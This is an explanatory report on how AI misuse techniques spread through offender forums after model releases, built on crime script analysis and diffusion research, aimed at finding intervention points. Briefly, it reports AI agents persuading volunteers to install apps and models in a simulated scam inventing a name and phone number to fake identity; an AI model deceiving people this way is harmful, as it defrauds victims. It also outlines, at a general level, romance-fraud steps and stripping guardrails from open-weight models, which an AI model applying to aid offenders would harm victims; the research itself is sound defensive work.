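# How misuse know-how spreads through online communities after an AI model is released, and where it can be interrupted

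## Crime scripts, communities and what changes when a model is released

AI misuse know-how is the knowledge and skill a person needs to commit an offence with the help of an AI model. When a company releases a new model, a small number of people work out how to misuse it, and some of them pass on what they find. They post instructions on forums, swap tips in chat groups, or sell a finished tool to buyers who never learn how it works. Researchers use the term "diffusion" for the way a technique spreads over time, through communication, from its first users to others.

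How far a technique spreads can matter as much as whether it exists. An expert who keeps a method private may do serious damage, but only as much as one person has time for. When thousands of beginners use the same method, the problem is different and needs different remedies. To find those remedies, researchers need to know how offenders carry out a crime and how they learn to do it. Criminologists were studying both questions long before chatbots existed.

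### Crime scripts

The idea of a script comes from cognitive science. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson suggested that people handle familiar situations using a stored sequence of events. Their favourite example was the restaurant, where a customer goes in, waits for a table, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Anyone who knows this sequence can manage in a restaurant they have never visited.

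In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, carried the idea over to crime. A crime script is a step-by-step account of what offenders must do before, during and after an offence. As in the theatre, it has scenes, a cast, props and locations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, a guide for police analysts, contains a simplified version of Cornish's script for joyriding, with possible responses at each stage:

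| Stage | What the joyrider does | What someone else can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets tools or a duplicate key, picks a companion | Control sales of the equipment |
| Entry | Goes into a parking lot | Install barriers, hire attendants, reduce the entrances |
| Waiting | Hangs around without drawing notice | Run cameras and regular patrols |
| Choosing | Passes over alarmed cars, settles on one | Protect tempting cars visibly |
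| Theft | Gets in and starts the engine | Fit alarms and immobilisers, open up sightlines |
| Exit | Drives out of the lot | Put an attendant or barrier at the exit |
| Aftermath | Drives for fun, dumps the car, sets fire to it | Track vehicles, watch the dumping sites |

Prevention researchers use scripts because every row is an intervention point, a step that someone other than the offender can make harder, riskier or less rewarding. Most people would call only the fifth row the crime. Cornish worked in situational crime prevention, which tries to change offenders' circumstances rather than their motives. He complained that designers of preventive measures had only fragments of information about most crimes, and so concentrated on a few promising points such as the choice of target. He also noticed that criminal law already applies to the earlier scenes, through offences such as conspiracy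 and going equipped.

A crime script is useful only if it is specific. Cornish ranked scripts by how general they are, from theft of property through robbery and robbery from the person to subway mugging, and advised analysts to start with the most specific. Two thieves may steal the same car in the same way, but if one wants to race it and the other wants to export it, nearly everything that happens afterwards will differ.

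Researchers have since written crime scripts for many online offences, including credit card fraud and the trade in stolen data. *Child sexual abuse material on the darknet*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, divides that offending into set-up, completion and continuation. Its data came from interviews with online investigators, so the script describes what investigators have been able to observe. Cornish preferred to combine offenders' own accounts with other sources, and he wanted to include failed and abandoned attempts because they show where a crime is difficult.

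The standard worry about blocking a step is displacement, where offending moves to another place, method or time after an intervention. Cornish approached this by splitting "ringing", which means stealing cars, disguising them and reselling them, into five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If ringers know two methods for each scene, they have 2⁵ = 32 routes to the same money. Removing one method from one scene leaves 16 routes, and removing both leaves none. This count overstates the offender's options, since many combinations would fail in practice and ringers settle on a few that work. Still, it suggests that a good intervention point is a step with few substitutes.

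Scripts change as methods pass between offenders. Joyriders in Britain began burning the cars they had finished with. Cornish suspected that they had borrowed the practice from armed robbers or terrorists, who burned vehicles to destroy forensic evidence. He thought the joyriders continued it more for the excitement than to destroy evidence. He also thought criminologists had neglected this kind of borrowing, and pointed them to Everett Rogers's work on how innovations spread.

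### Access, instructions and skill

Three things can reach a newcomer after a model's release, and each can spread separately. The simplest is access to the tool, through an account, a download or a stolen login. Access can also be resold. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a seller who asked $80 for accounts carrying a Google AI subscription worth $250 a month. The second is written instructions, the guides and examples that people post for others to follow. The third is practised skill, the ability to carry out a step under real conditions, notice when it goes wrong and fix it.

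Baking shows why access and instructions do not give someone skill. A beginner buys a good oven and follows a good sourdough recipe, which says the dough is ready to bake when it has risen enough and feels springy. The first loaf comes out flat. The starter may have been weak, the kitchen cold, or the rise too short. An experienced baker can often tell which by cutting the loaf open, but the beginner cannot, even with the same oven and recipe.

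Cornish took his account of this gap from a psychological theory in which practice turns "knowing that" into "knowing how". A learner starts by working through many small steps one at a time. Steps that regularly follow one another fuse into larger units, until the learner can do the whole sequence with little thought. By then, the expert may find it harder to recall the original instructions. If that is right, the person who is best at a step may be bad at explaining it in a forum tutorial.

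Know-how here means the instructions, judgment and practice that a step requires, as distinct from access to a tool. The skill barrier is the ability a newcomer must have before a technique works for them. AI blurs the distinction between know-how and tools, because a chatbot is a tool that also writes instructions and answers questions when those instructions fail. Whether it can replace practice is an empirical question. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, found that on hacking forums the benefits of AI had gone largely to people who could already code.

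### Hosted and open-weight models

Developers release models in two main forms. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, and users send it requests and receive only its answers. An open-weight model is a set of files, chiefly the billions of numbers (the "weights") that training produced. Anyone can download them and run or retrain the model on their own machine.

Most developers add guardrails, which are safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests or block them. Some are trained into the model's weights as a tendency to refuse. Others are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer requests that its guardrails should stop.

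Once a jailbreak becomes public, the developer of a hosted model can retrain it, tighten the filters or close the accounts of people who use the jailbreak. Everyone gets the new version, including those who would rather keep the old one. A downloaded model, however, stays as it was. Hughes, Collier and Thomas call such models "frozen in time", and a jailbreak that works on the files today will still work on them next year. The user can also leave out the external filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. Low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model by training a small add-on, has made this retraining possible on consumer hardware.

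Hosted and local models also differ in how visible their use is. Conversations with a hosted chatbot pass through the developer's systems, where Hughes, Collier and Thomas point out that police could monitor users. A model running on a home computer sends no record to anyone. Dupont and colleagues found that forum members valued local models for this privacy and for their looser restrictions. They also found members who thought local models were hopeless for serious work, because a model on a gaming computer could not come close to the speed and depth of commercial ones.

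The form of release determines who can intervene afterwards. The developer of a hosted model can intervene at any later date, but the developer of an open-weight model has its last real chance before publication. After that, intervention falls to the sites that distribute retrained versions, the companies that rent out computing power, payment firms and the police.

### Where offenders talk, and what researchers can see

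Open hacking forums are the best-studied communities. *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) reviews 99 studies and describes how forums are usually organised, with boards for each subject, threads within a board and posts in order within a thread. Some forums also let members award each other reputation points. Researchers can see who first raised a technique, who answered and when, and sometimes how other members regarded them. The largest academic collection, CrimeBB at the University of Cambridge, holds more than 100 million posts from 34 forums and goes back over 20 years. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes forums as key entry points for aspiring cybercriminals, with tutorials for newcomers and opportunities to recruit and vet them.

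On boards modelled on Reddit, votes move posts up or down the page. Votes give researchers only a rough sign of what readers found useful, because people with many bot accounts can manufacture them. Dark-web forums look much like other forums, but visitors need an anonymity network such as Tor to reach them. Dread, a Reddit-style board on the dark web, supplied 26 of the 163 discussions that Dupont and colleagues analysed.

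Telegram and Discord groups are harder to study because messages arrive in a running stream, often without the titled threads that let a researcher follow one subject from question to answer. The volume of messages is also large. In November 2025 Flare Systems, the company that supplied Dupont's data, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, as well as more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels.

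Invitation-only groups are the hardest to study. Administrators admit people whom members vouch for or who survive a vetting process, and they ban accounts that behave like a researcher's software. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil spent five years quietly copying one closed Russian-English forum. Their collection of about 1.3 million posts from 2005 to 2025 is, to their knowledge, the largest of its kind open to researchers, but it is only a little over one per cent of the size of CrimeBB. Outsiders know less about more selective communities, which is where one would expect the more capable offenders to talk.

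Even a complete archive shows only what members wrote, and members exaggerate. Dupont and colleagues warn that members may also keep their most valuable methods to themselves, and that an unknown number of posts come from security analysts posing as criminals. Researchers' own choices also leave gaps. Of the 99 studies in the 2024 review, 96 per cent used English-language forums, and about three-quarters did not check their findings against outside evidence.

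Communities also move. After police action against established forums such as BreachForums and XSS, Europol saw users migrate to smaller, invitation-only spaces, and successor forums appeared within weeks. This is another example of displacement, and it makes post counts an unreliable measure of success. A forum may go quiet because offenders have stopped or because they have moved to where observers can't see them.

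### Learning from others, and buying instead of learning

Social learning theory offers one explanation for why would-be offenders join communities when they could find guides with a search. Edwin Sutherland in the 1940s, and later Ronald Akers, argued that people learn offending from those they associate with. They are more likely to offend when the people around them do so and approve of it, and when they expect more reward than punishment. Newcomers also learn by watching what others do and copying it. A forum can supply all of this along with the technical content, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that new members valued the company and the shared identity as much as the knowledge. Dupont and colleagues regard the theory as a good account of why people take up cybercrime, but a poor one of how techniques change while attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

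Many offenders buy criminal tools, access or labour instead of learning to do the work themselves, a trade known as crime-as-a-service. Hughes, Collier and Thomas trace its origins to early hacking tools that were difficult to use. A side trade grew up in helping customers set up the tools, and sellers found that they earned more by running them for the customer. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) lists stolen data, intrusion services and criminal web hosting among the goods now sold. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who had been renting out phone numbers from a bank of at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards. Customers did not need to know how to run the equipment, and Europol reports that they used the service to open more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for fraud.

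A newcomer who lacks a skill can learn it through practice, get help from a model, or pay someone who already has it. For any AI-assisted offence, the questions are which steps of the crime script spread after a model's release, to whom, and who can still interrupt them.

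## Writing a crime script for an AI-assisted offence

An analyst starts by choosing one offence at the most specific of Cornish's levels, the "track". In one workable track, a lone offender uses a hosted chatbot to write to people on a dating app, persuades one of them to send money, and then withdraws it. "AI-enabled fraud" is too broad, since it covers both forging invoices with a chatbot and courting widowers on a dating app.

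The analyst next chooses sources, lists the steps, and records what each step requires and who could obstruct it. The question of which steps AI changes should wait until this is done. An analyst who starts with AI will tend to overestimate how many steps involve it, and may overlook ordinary steps the offence also depends on, such as opening a bank account.

### Two published scripts and what their sources leave out

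For *Child sexual abuse material on the darknet*, Benoit Leclerc and colleagues interviewed 29 Australian police investigators and used the six interviews with those who had worked on darknet cases. They explained the method, showed each investigator two sample scripts and asked what steps offenders take. The interviewer sketched the script during the conversation and summarised it so that the investigator could correct it. The team then lined up the six scripts in a spreadsheet and merged them into one with three phases. In the set-up phase, offenders learn that the darknet exists and get onto it. In the completion phase, they join a site, hide their identity, get to know other members, and view and share material. In the third phase, they leave, carry on as before or become more involved.

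*Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* (O'Hara et al., 2020) draws on 19 New Zealand court transcripts covering 18 people who had misused intimate images of a current or former partner. The researchers coded the offences in each transcript, sorted them into categories from an earlier study, looked for recurring patterns and drafted scripts, checking back against the transcripts as they went. They found three tracks: sharing, or threatening to share, images that the partner had let the offender have; taking images from the partner's phone; and filming in secret. They wrote a separate script for each track because they thought merging them would make the result less accurate. All three scripts have eight stages because they follow a template borrowed from a script of child sexual abuse, so the number of stages is not a finding about these cases.

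| | Darknet abuse forums | Image abuse by partners |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Six investigators | 19 court transcripts |
| What it describes | A typical offender | Particular offences |
| Structure | One script with three phases | Three scripts with eight stages each |
| Variation | Mainly at the end, when offenders leave, continue or go further | Throughout, since each track has its own script |
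| Intervention points | Any step could be one; detail left to later research | Measures for each stage, such as compulsory two-step login and faster removal of images |

Investigators meet many offenders and can describe routines that no single case file would reveal. But they know mainly the offenders who came to police attention, and they rely on memory. Merging six accounts into one also hides differences between offenders. Leclerc and colleagues call investigators arguably the most accurate source for a script like theirs, but that seems too strong for the early steps, which offenders take before police are watching.

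Court files may omit how a defendant learned to commit the offence, because a judge has more need to know what the defendant did. The New Zealand transcripts also lacked ages for 10 of the 18 offenders, and 11 transcripts did not give the length of the relationship. They cover only cases in which a victim came forward, prosecutors brought a case, and the court published its decision.

*A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways* (Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 romance fraudsters in Ghana, ten of them still active, and on eight US court cases. Six of the eight cases centre on people who moved the money, including a victim who had unknowingly passed on nearly $290,000. The interviews contain much more about the earlier stages. Newcomers came in through brothers, cousins and neighbours. They ran errands and answered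 messages for established fraudsters, who showed them how to build a profile and then had them build one alone. With only the court files, the researchers could have described the laundering step in detail but would have had almost nothing to write about training.

The interviews also leave out people who tried romance fraud and soon gave up, because every participant had at least three years' experience. Those people could say a lot about the skill barrier. Forum posts fill some of this gap because beginners ask for help there, and researchers have pieced together a six-stage fraud chain from posts on Dread. It is safest to use at least two kinds of source and to note beside each step which one it came from.

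### Recording what each step requires

For every step, the analyst records the actors, tools, know-how, alternatives and possible intervention points. An illustrative script for the lone romance fraudster might look like this:

| Step | Actors | Tools | Know-how | Alternatives | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a tool | Offender, perhaps a reseller | Chatbot account | Very little | Another model, a ready-made playbook | Model developer |
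| Make content | Offender or profile supplier | Chatbot, photographs | Which persona a target will believe | Recycled profile | Model developer, dating app |
| Keep accounts open | Offender or account seller | Phone numbers, email addresses | What makes an app suspicious | Bought accounts, another app | Dating app, phone company |
| Win the victim's trust | Offender, sometimes a mentor | Messaging app | Patience, and when to ask for money | A more experienced partner | Messaging app, friends and family |
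| Cash out | Offender, money mule | Bank account | How to move money before the bank reacts | Gift cards, cryptocurrency | Banks, shops, exchanges |

(A money mule is someone who lets criminals pass money through their account, knowingly or not.)

Someone other than the main offender may supply the know-how for a step. In testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the criminologist David Maimon described a supply chain behind romance fraud in which suppliers set up profiles using stolen pictures or hijacked accounts, and increasingly AI-generated images. An offender who buys such a profile needs money for the second step but hardly any skill.

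The column for alternatives usually takes the most work to fill in, and it gives the best warning of displacement. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines 50 studies into a nine-scene script of romance scams. Its payment scene alone includes five routes: bank transfers, money-transfer companies, gift cards, cryptocurrency and fake apps that the scammers built. A warning at the gift-card counter affects only one of these routes and leaves the other four open.

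Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan also drew arrows from later stages of the script back to earlier ones. When a victim hesitates to pay, scammers often return to the courtship and try again later. After the victim stops paying, the scammers may come back posing as someone who can recover the lost money. The script sets out a range of possible actions, so an analyst still has to find out which combinations offenders choose in practice.

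### Marking the steps that AI changes

AI can make a step more likely to succeed, speed it up, offer another way to do it, or make it unnecessary. In all three tracks that O'Hara and colleagues found, for example, the offender has to get hold of a real intimate image. Someone who fakes the image with a generator can skip that step, so a stronger lock on the victim's phone won't help. These effects call for different responses, so the analyst should record which one applies.

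*Describing attacks with crime script analysis*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, marks the steps in this way for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a senior colleague of the victim and asks for an urgent payment. The first four of the seven steps are preparation, such as choosing a victim and a person to impersonate. AI can automate all four, and it can also tailor the message in step five. Researching victims used to take so long that fraudsters mostly targeted larger businesses, but small organisations can now be worth the effort. The article gives the example of a community sports club whose treasurer noticed that the tone of an email was wrong.

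Cisco Talos considers step six, delivery, the best place to intervene because email providers can slow or block an account that sends unusual volumes. Talos reasons from an example and did not test the claim, but it is plausible because a fraudster who uses AI to reach many small targets has to send more messages, which makes them easier to notice.

The later steps seem to have changed less. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a report by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, criminals use AI in ransomware attacks for steps ranging from choosing targets to negotiating with victims, but nobody has yet observed them using it for laundering. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because payment records may not show what software helped to plan the payments.

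For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders about how scam companies in Southeast Asia divide their labour. Most were trafficking survivors whom the companies had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent made first contact with victims and built trust, mostly by text and from a playbook. The other 13 per cent ran the operation, extracted the money, laundered it and maintained the technology. Models might therefore take over most of the labour while the fraud still depends on a small group of specialists.

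### A worked example

Suppose analysts could estimate how often the lone romance fraudster gets through each step. The rates below are invented for illustration. Each is the share of attempts reaching a step that get past it.

| Step | Older model | New model | New model and stricter account checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a tool | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Make content | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep accounts open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
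| Win the victim's trust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cash out | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Completed frauds per 1,000 attempts** | **2.4** | **4.3** | **2.2** |

An attempt succeeds only if it passes every step, so the rates multiply. With the older model, the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0024, or 2.4 completed frauds per 1,000 attempts. A new model that writes better messages and profiles raises the second rate from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases completed frauds to 4.3 per 1,000. If the dating app then halves the share of fraudulent accounts that survive, the figure falls to 2.2, below where it started, even though the app has no control over the model.

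The new model multiplied the result by 1.8 and the app multiplied it by 0.5, for a combined factor of 0.9. Halving any step in a chain like this has the same effect on the result, so defenders can choose whichever step is easiest to halve, even if it doesn't involve AI.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect writing model would raise the total only from 4.3 to 4.8, because content creation already succeeds nine times in ten. The trust rate is 0.05, so it could in principle rise twentyfold. Once models write well enough, it is more useful to track whether they are getting better at winning trust.

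### Retries, dependent steps and more attempts

Real offenders get more than one try, because a scammer can open a new account when an app closes the old one. One fraudster interviewed by Abubakari and colleagues started out with about 20 SIM cards for this purpose. If each new account survives with probability p, the chance that at least one of n accounts survives is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three tries, a survival rate of 0.3 becomes 0.66, and a rate of 0.15 becomes 0.39. There are then 5.3 frauds per 1,000 attempts with the older model and 5.6 with the new model and stricter checks. The checks still help, but they no longer bring fraud below the older model's level.

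This formula assumes the tries are independent. An app that recognises the phone or payment card behind a closed account can make the second and third tries much less likely to succeed. Blocking repeat accounts may therefore achieve more than catching a few more first accounts.

The steps can also depend on each other. Better writing may improve the profile and also help to win the victim's trust two steps later. In a study by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46 per cent and the human partner 18 per cent. If the trust rate in the example rose in the same proportion, from 0.05 to about 0.13, the result with stricter checks and no retries would rise from 2.2 to 5.5 per 1,000.

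The trial is too small to provide a figure for a real script. The participants had volunteered to talk to strangers, and the human partners had six hours' training, while real scammers may have months of practice. The AI also recommended a productivity tool, while the human recommended a puzzle game. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the trust rate stays fixed.

Dependence between steps may also lower offenders' success rate. If a new model attracts beginners who could not previously write a convincing profile, they may be worse at every later step. If their arrival lowered the average trust rate from 0.05 to 0.03, the new model would yield 2.6 frauds per 1,000 attempts instead of 4.3. The number of frauds could still rise, because more people would be trying.

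The largest omission from the simple calculation is the number of attempts. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. The buyer paid in 61 per cent of 1,200 simulated conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The payment rate is weak evidence about real people, since the simulated buyers had instructions to pay once certain conditions were met. The cost is more informative, but it covers only the conversation and excludes marketplace accounts, listings and payment accounts.

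At such prices an offender can afford many more attempts. In the original example without retries, about 11 per cent more attempts would cancel the benefit of the stricter checks. Making ten times as many attempts, 10,000, would produce about 22 completed frauds instead of 2.4. Romance fraud is likely to scale less easily than a furniture scam, because a courtship takes weeks of messages, while the typical paying buyer in the furniture scam had agreed by the third turn. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for model use.

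### The rate-limiting step

A crime script can have what chemists call a rate-limiting step, the slowest step in a reaction, which sets the pace of the whole reaction however fast the others go. In the simple calculation, though, no step limits the others, because a 10 per cent improvement at any step raises the result by 10 per cent. This is true even of winning trust, which has the lowest success rate in the example.

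A step with a fixed capacity can cap the number of successful frauds. Suppose the offender makes 10,000 attempts with the new model and faces the stricter account checks. The rates alone would allow about 22 frauds. But if the offender's money mules can handle only ten payments before their banks close the accounts, the total is ten, and more or better messages won't raise it. A developer who halved the content rate to 0.45 wouldn't lower the total, because the rates would still allow 10.8 frauds. If the banks halved the mules' capacity, the total would fall to five.

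With 1,000 attempts, the same mules would have had spare capacity. AI can reduce the time an offender spends on conversation, so that the supply of bank accounts becomes the limit instead. An intervention that worked well before a model's release may then lose most of its effect, and one that had seemed pointless may become valuable.

Analysts rarely have figures like these, so they look for signs of scarcity. A resource may be limiting if its price rises while other prices fall, or if offenders complain about shortages. Another sign is where offenders assign their best people. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam companies passed victims to senior staff as soon as trust was established, because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work. This suggests that skill in extracting money is scarce, although managers may also want to control the money.

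### How scripts go wrong

Some scripts are too general to be useful. A step called "use AI to deceive the victim" doesn't show who should act. Even "win the victim's trust" may be too broad. In Squire's simulations, when the seller went along with the scam, three of the four types of buyer paid in about nine out of ten conversations. The fourth type wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, and paid in only 21 per cent. Some models got past this by inventing a name and phone number. An average across all four types would hide that proof of identity was the obstacle, and that a marketplace could make such proof harder to fake.

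Scripts built only from caught offenders describe the methods of people who failed to stay hidden. If the police mostly find fraudsters through careless bank transfers, careless transfers will look like a normal part of the offence, and the script will omit what more careful offenders do. Victims' reports can correct some of this because they include cases where nobody was caught, but victims see only the steps that involve them. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan reviewed ten earlier models of romance scams and found that none used information directly from offenders.

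Scripts also go out of date. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan searched the research databases in November 2024, so their 2025 script rests on studies of older methods. They warn that it will be accurate for only a limited time as scammers adopt AI, and nobody has yet tested it against new cases. An analyst should date each script and note which models offenders could use at the time. After a major release, the columns for tools and alternatives need checking first, and the completion rates need checking even if the steps stay the same.

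Language models may speed up this work. *BEACON* (2025) describes a system that reads written accounts of cybercrimes and labels the steps in the offence and the psychological tactics used on the victim. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign each message in a set from the chat app Line to a stage in a seven-stage model of romance scams.

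*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) adds a statistical check for phone and chat scams. Its researchers label the intent of each thing a scammer says, then compare how often one intent follows another with how often it would by chance. A large difference suggests the scammer is following a routine. They use the sequences to train a model to infer the script from the first part of a conversation. The training data also include an equal number of harmless examples, in which a real police officer issues a summons, so the model does not learn to treat every police call as a scam.

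All three systems depend on stages or labels that people chose beforehand. They can sort many new cases quickly, but if a new AI model gives offenders a step that nobody has named, the systems may file it under an existing label. Analysts should therefore read the cases that don't fit the existing labels well, since a new method would probably turn up there first.

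## Measuring how a technique spreads through a forum

A crime script shows which steps a new AI technique could help with. Researchers use forum archives to find out how many offenders have adopted the technique, and how fast. Two models help them decide what to look for. One is Everett Rogers's account of how people adopt something new, which Cornish recommended to criminologists. The other treats a type of cybercrime as a young business, so researchers look for what lets it grow.

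### How people adopt something new

In the early 1960s, Rogers developed his model, which divides the decision to adopt an innovation into five stages. In the knowledge stage, a person learns that the innovation exists and roughly how it works. In the persuasion stage, they form an opinion of it, often by talking to peers. In the decision stage, they adopt or reject it, usually after a trial. In the implementation stage, they put it to use. In the confirmation stage, they check whether it did what they hoped, then keep, adapt or abandon it.

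Someone who lives off false refund claims might read on a forum that a chatbot writes good complaint letters. She asks other members whether shops fall for them, tries one on a cheap order, and then uses the chatbot every week. Two months later she goes back to her old templates because her refunds haven't improved. Her question is her only post, and it dates from the persuasion stage, so the forum's archive doesn't show that she later adopted the technique and then dropped it.

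Rogers also listed five attributes that affect how fast people adopt an innovation: its advantage over what they already do, its compatibility with their needs and values, its complexity, how easily they can try it, and how easily they can see it working for others. Adoption depends on how people perceive these attributes, so an analyst has to read members' posts as well as count them. A free chatbot, for example, is easy to try, but offenders hide their methods and earnings, so other members can't easily see whether it is helping anyone.

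The best-known part of the model sorts adopters by when they adopt. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent are early adopters, the early majority and late majority are 34 per cent each, and the last 16 per cent are laggards. These percentages come from cutting a bell curve of adoption dates at its average and at one and two standard deviations from it, so they are the same for every innovation. An analyst can't apply them without knowing how many people will eventually adopt. Suppose 500 accounts have used a technique so far. They are the innovators if 20,000 accounts eventually use it, but if the final number is 600, the technique has almost finished spreading.

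Dupont and colleagues applied the model to their 163 forum discussions and concluded that in the first half of 2025 criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with expertise limited to a small core of innovators. They based this on what members discussed, since nobody knows the final number of adopters. They also think the model needs an addition to fit crime, because early diffusion researchers mostly studied innovations that somebody wanted to promote, such as farming methods, whereas police and security companies want criminal innovations to fail. They suggest also recording "change retardants", such as contradictory advice, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures.

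### How a crime grows as a business

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, compare cybercriminals to the founders of technology start-ups. Their framework has six stages, and each calls for different data:

| Stage | What the analyst asks | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What had to exist before this crime was possible? | Release dates, new payment systems |
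| Barriers to entry | What skills or resources does a newcomer need? | Beginners' questions, failed attempts, start-up costs |
| Pathways to scale | How could a one-person trick become a large operation? | Tools and services for sale, job adverts |
| Bottlenecks | What slows its growth? | Shortages, complaints, rising prices |
| Weak defenders | Why have the people who could stop it not done so? | Account closures, arrests, time taken to respond |
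| Saturation | What finally limits it? | Earnings per offender, number of victims left |

Unlike an ordinary start-up, a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it must pay for new products out of its profits, according to a Light Blue Touchpaper (a blog by Cambridge security researchers) post about the paper. A technique can therefore attract a lot of interest on a forum but never become a product, because nobody can afford to develop it.

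A technique that most offenders use has succeeded under Rogers's model, but under Anderson and colleagues' model it may be close to saturation, the point at which a method earns less because too many people use it or too few victims remain. Hughes and colleagues found signs that saturation is already limiting some AI-assisted schemes. Forum members may also stop discussing a technique because it has become routine rather than because they have given it up. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs data on prices or earnings as well as posts.

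### Why mentions are not adopters

Neither model includes the number of times members mention a technique, which is the easiest figure for researchers to collect. Imagine a thread with 20 posts that name a particular chatbot. A seller wrote eight of them, five people each asked once whether it works, three sceptics wrote six posts calling it a scam, and one person wrote that he had used it. A count gives 20 mentions, but only one person claims to have adopted the chatbot. Another 30 people may have read the thread and tried the chatbot without posting.

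Dupont and colleagues started with 12,707 forum threads that an automated search had returned for malicious uses of AI. They kept 163, after removing irrelevant threads and leaving out sexual images, dubious investment schemes and bare lists of tools. Even in this selection, 17.6 per cent of the discussion was about members' doubts and worries, including some flat refusals to use AI.

Techniques also change as they spread, which Rogers called re-invention. Dupont and colleagues found forum members planning to turn general-purpose models into call-centre assistants, spam tools and automated ransom negotiators. A search for a technique's original name may miss its later versions.

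Counting accounts instead of mentions prevents a seller who posts often from inflating the count. An analyst can then read each account's posts and record the furthest of Rogers's adoption stages supported by evidence such as a question, a trial or repeated use. This takes much longer than a keyword search, so with a large archive it is practical only for a sample.

### Nine communities on Dread

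*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to trace AI through a fraud forum. It covers Dread, a dark-web forum divided into communities by subject. The researchers started with the community called Fraud and listed the 20 others that its members mentioned most. They then removed general discussion boards, the official boards of criminal marketplaces, and communities with fewer than 100 posts. This left nine communities, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from 50,761 accounts between February 2018 and January 2026.

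The researchers sorted the nine communities into six stages of fraud:

| Stage | Communities | Accounts | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (technical tools) | Hacking | 15,025 | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition (stolen data) | Carding, Skimmers | 19,720 | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique (methods of fraud) | Fraud, Refunds | 25,638 | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
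| Identity (forged documents) | FakeID, Forgeries | 5,426 | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution (attacks on banks) | Banks | 2,065 | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction (laundering) | Laundromat | 3,478 | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Sundriyal and colleagues call the first three stages "upstream" and the last three "downstream". They assign a stage to each community, not to each post, so a question about laundering counts as technique if someone asks it in the Fraud community. The nine communities also differ in how much business their members do in public. Posts in the identity and execution communities typically draw only two comments, and the researchers think many of these posts work like adverts, with the rest of the conversation in private messages. A technique could therefore be common among those members but hardly appear in the archive.

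Sundriyal and colleagues searched for discussion of AI using 32 expressions, including the names of chatbots, image generators and tools sold to criminals. At least one expression appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 per cent of the total. The hacking community wrote 62 per cent of these. The researchers conclude that AI has entered fraud through the upstream communities and has barely reached those downstream.

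The paper's own figures suggest that the main contrast is between the hacking community and everyone else. Without that community, AI appears only slightly more often in upstream content (0.14 per cent) than in downstream content (0.11 per cent). Relative to how much they write, members of the forgery communities mention AI about as often as members of the main fraud communities, and twice as often as those who deal in stolen cards. Execution and extraction do look low, with eight mentions between them, compared with about 25 expected at the 0.14 per cent rate.

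A keyword search can count posts that aren't about AI and miss posts that are. The matched terms include "GPT", which in some online communities stands for "get paid to", a type of website that pays people for small tasks. "Gemini" is a Google model and also a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers narrowed some ambiguous terms and checked samples of the matches, but they give no error rate. False matches might account for some of the 58 AI mentions that appeared in the technique communities before ChatGPT existed. The researchers attribute those mentions to talk of machine learning and statistics. The search can also miss mentions because its list of terms doesn't include the bare word "AI", so it wouldn't count a member who wrote "I got AI to do the letter".

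### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sundriyal and colleagues found 83 mentions of AI in the 58 months before that date, or 1.4 a month, and 1,019 afterwards. They divide the later count by 35 months to get 29.1 a month, 20.3 times the earlier rate. But the period from December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months, which gives 26.8 a month, or 18.7 times the earlier rate.

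That correction is small. A bigger problem is that many search terms are names of products that did not exist before the release. "ChatGPT" alone accounts for 375 matches. Dropping that term would leave at least 644 later mentions, or about 17 a month, which is still 12 times the earlier rate. Interest in AI clearly rose, but the size of the measured increase depends on which search terms are used.

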